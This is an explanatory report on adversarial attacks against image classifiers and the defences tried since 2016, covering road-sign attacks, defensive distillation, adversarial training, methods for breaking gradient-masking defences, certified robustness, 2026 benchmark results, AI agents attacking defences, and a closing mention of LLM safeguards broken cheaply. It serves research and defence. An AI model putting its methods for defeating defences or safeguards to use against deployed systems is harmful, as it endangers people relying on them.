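Ma and colleagues' patterns fooled the commercial systems in production cars from two leading brands 97% of the time, across different types and positions of sign. This was a black-box test, so the low success rate in the earlier study reflected the attacks available then as well as the strength of the cars' systems. Two systems are too few to give a rate for cars in general. Steenbrugge described a car that fails to recognise a real stop sign, whereas these cars detect signs that aren't there. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision.

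## Have the proposed defences worked?

Around the start of 2018, the two well-known ways to protect an image classifier were adversarial training and defensive distillation. Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples and training the model on them with their correct labels. Defensive distillation means training a second network to imitate the probabilities that a first network gives. According to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), only these two methods had so far provided a significant defence, and an attacker with enough computing power could easily break either one.

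### Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

A classifier first gives each label a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score for label i, its probability is

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe defensive distillation in four steps:

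1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use it at that temperature to produce probabilities for every training image. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, still at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

These softer labels were meant to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. In early tests, distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

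Carlini and Wagner traced much of this success to rounding. Because training at T = 100 divides every score by 100, the network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. At T = 1, those scores are no longer divided by 100. Suppose an ordinary network gives two labels scores of 5 and 0, for probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. If the distilled network gives 500 and 0, the second probability is about 7 × 10<sup>−218</sup>, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in.

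Distilled networks still had adversarial examples. Dividing the scores by T before calculating the gradient was enough to make Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 search work again. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), a short paper from the same month as Papernot and McDaniel's report, Carlini and Wagner made a distilled network give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The new attacks in their longer paper succeeded on every image tested. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (January 2018) still treated distillation as a popular defence and reported only as a claim that it had been broken.

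OpenAI used a thought experiment to explain why hiding the gradient (gradient masking) does not remove a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Suppose a model reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". An attacker can make a tiny change to the picture and see whether the cat figure rises. If the model reports only "airplane", a tiny change has no visible effect and the gradient disappears. But the model still misclassifies the same pictures, and an attacker can find such pictures by using a substitute model.

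When OpenAI published its explainer in February 2017, it thought that adversarial training also masked gradients accidentally. Researchers at MIT published a stronger version of the method four months later.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a formula:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x,y)</sub> [ max<sub>|δ<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε</sub> J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

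As before, θ is the network's weights, J its error, x an image and y the correct label. The perturbation δ can change each pixel value by at most ε. The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that causes the largest error. E averages that largest error over the images, and training adjusts the weights to make the average as small as possible.

Finding the exact worst perturbation is too hard for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack that takes many small steps. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, one training step went like this:

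1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within ε of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient for the pixels and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the error. Bring back any value that has moved more than 8 from where it began. Do this seven times.
3. Calculate the gradient for the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower the error.

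A pixel with an original value of 100, for example, has to stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and every step raises it, it goes to 105, then 107, then stops at 108.

The seven attack steps add seven gradient calculations to the one in ordinary training, so each training step takes roughly eight times as much computing. The network also has to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, some assigned every image the same label.

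The best CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried at ε = 8/255. It got 87.3% of unaltered images right, compared with 95.2% for the same design after normal training. On handwritten digits, accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.3% at ε = 0.3. They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

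One version of adversarial training needs less computation because it uses the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step. The network may learn to handle only the narrow range of pictures that this attack produces and stay vulnerable to others. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes an extreme case at ε = 12/255, where a network trained this way classified 80.23% of ordinary images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Testing it only on ordinary images would not have revealed the problem.

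### Why a defence has to face an adaptive attack

In February 2018, two months before Steenbrugge's interview appeared, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reviewed nine defences that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. All came from papers accepted by that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the perturbation limits that the defences' inventors had set.

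They designed a different way around each kind of obstacle. Some defences clean up the image before the classifier receives it. For example, a defence could round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can still run the image through the rounding but leave that step out when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but the rounded image is close enough to the original that the gradient is a good guide over many steps.

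Other defences altered the image at random, so a gradient from one run was unreliable on the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over many random alterations, as in the attack that produced the 3D-printed turtle. A few defences passed the image through a long loop of calculations, which made the gradient vanish or grow out of control. The team got around this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

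Accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defences, and to zero for four of those six. These figures are for each defence alone, though some papers had combined theirs with adversarial training. The two defences that didn't hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about the ε it was designed for, close to what they had reported. The other kept 15% at half that ε.

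All of these defences had passed peer review, and their inventors had argued that they would resist adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. That claim is hard to test convincingly because a defender has to show that no attack works, when an attacker needs to find only one that does. Inventors also have little incentive to spend months trying to break their own defences.

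Athalye and colleagues listed some signs that a test is too weak. Two are a one-step attack that does better than a many-step attack, since extra steps should help, and a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture. If it sometimes fails, the attack is flawed, and the network may not be robust at all.

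### What a certified defence guarantees

An attack can show only that a network is no more robust than a certain level. A certified defence provides a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit will change the network's label for a given image. If the proof is correct, no attack within that limit can break it. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their count for this reason.

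The proof is easy for a linear classifier, because the score can shift by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If that sum is 40 and an image's score is 0.5 above the threshold for "pig", no perturbation with ε below 0.0125 can change the label. For a deep network, the exact largest shift is usually too hard to calculate, so researchers prove a cautious limit instead. As a result, some safe images get no certificate.

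A certificate for ε = 2/255 doesn't cover a perturbation of 8/255 or a sticker on a road sign. It also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. A network that labelled every picture a cat would get a certificate for every picture, so the useful measure is the share of images that are both classified correctly and certified.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Most defences have no such proof, so researchers compare them by how well they survive a standard set of attacks. The best-known public ranking is RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, a combination of four white-box and black-box attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, reports that a large study using AutoAttack got lower robustness figures than the original publications in almost every case it checked. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* shows how much the choice of attack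 matters, scoring 51.31% against a standard attack with 50 steps but only 42.43% against AutoAttack. Because a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to each new defence, RobustBench's organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with the best ordinary ones in July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

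| Test images | ε | Highest robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is much higher than the 45.8% of 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the one Mądry and colleagues used. But the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the top scores had not improved for about two years. Those scores also come from large networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), recent methods still reach only about 50% on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network.

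Robust models are still worse at ordinary images. Bunzel compared nearly all of the 186 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the images and the type of perturbation. A company that rarely faces attackers might reasonably decide the protection isn't worth the extra mistakes.

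A robust accuracy of 70% means that an attacker can get a wrong label on about 300 of 1,000 test images, including any that the model would have got wrong anyway. An attacker who is given one random image succeeds 30% of the time, but one who has a copy of the model and can choose the image will do much better, because they can test the attack in private and use only an image on which it works. With ten random images to choose from, the chance that at least one will work is about 97% (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>).

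Those odds also apply only to the type of perturbation used in the test. *Auto-ART* (2026) tried several types on ten models from the leaderboard, and robust accuracy against the worst type was 23.5 points lower on average. An attacker can also change a few pixels by any amount instead of changing all of them slightly. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), altering 20 of the 1,024 pixels in CIFAR-10 images reduced one RobustBench model's accuracy to about 6%.

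A perfect score may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of training data. It predicted that robustness on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%, and that getting far beyond the record at the time by scaling up alone would be impractical. From a small test with people, the researchers estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%, because some perturbations change these tiny pictures so much that they no longer match their original labels. On that estimate, the best model is about 15 points below what is achievable, though it is 25 points below a perfect score.

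Far more defences exist than anyone has properly tested. RobustBench counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and says it is still unclear which approaches work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. To test whether AI agents could do this kind of analysis, they started with 1,652 papers that might describe a defence and narrowed them down to 211 that clearly did, differed enough from one another and had public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could get only 46 running, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The claims made for the rest would be hard for even an expert to check.

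In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, several agents together broke 87% of the defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in the paper, broke 30% of the originals. These results are for 2025 models. If agents become reliable at this work, researchers could test a new defence with an adaptive attack before publishing it, which would address one of the main reasons so many weak defences were published.

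### Did work on the fixes bring breakthroughs?

Steenbrugge predicted that research on fixes would very likely lead to exciting discoveries and potential breakthroughs in AI. He was right about discoveries. Robust training gave researchers networks to compare with ordinary ones, and Gorton and Lewis used this comparison to find signs that resistance to attack is associated with less superposition. Researchers also learned from failed defences to distinguish a robust network from one whose gradient is useless to an attacker. While studying the limits of robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues found a flaw in the standard test, which can count a model as wrong when the attack has changed what the picture shows.

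A breakthrough is harder to find. Adversarial training is a real advance, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues published their stronger version before Steenbrugge's video. Researchers have since improved it a great deal, but they have not produced a classifier that is both hard to fool and as accurate as an ordinary one. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even robustness to small perturbations as "largely unsolved".

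Failing to defend against small perturbations matters because a system that has to be secure against any attacker must also withstand weak ones. Rando and colleagues consider the objection that small perturbations were always a simplified problem, and that researchers have moved on to more realistic ones. The objection has some merit, since few real attackers would avoid changing any pixel by more than 8/255.

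They are also pessimistic about large language models, where an attacker can type anything and researchers often disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports more mixed results from July 2026. The safeguards of two leading models withstood every attack tried, while those of two others were broken for under $300 each.
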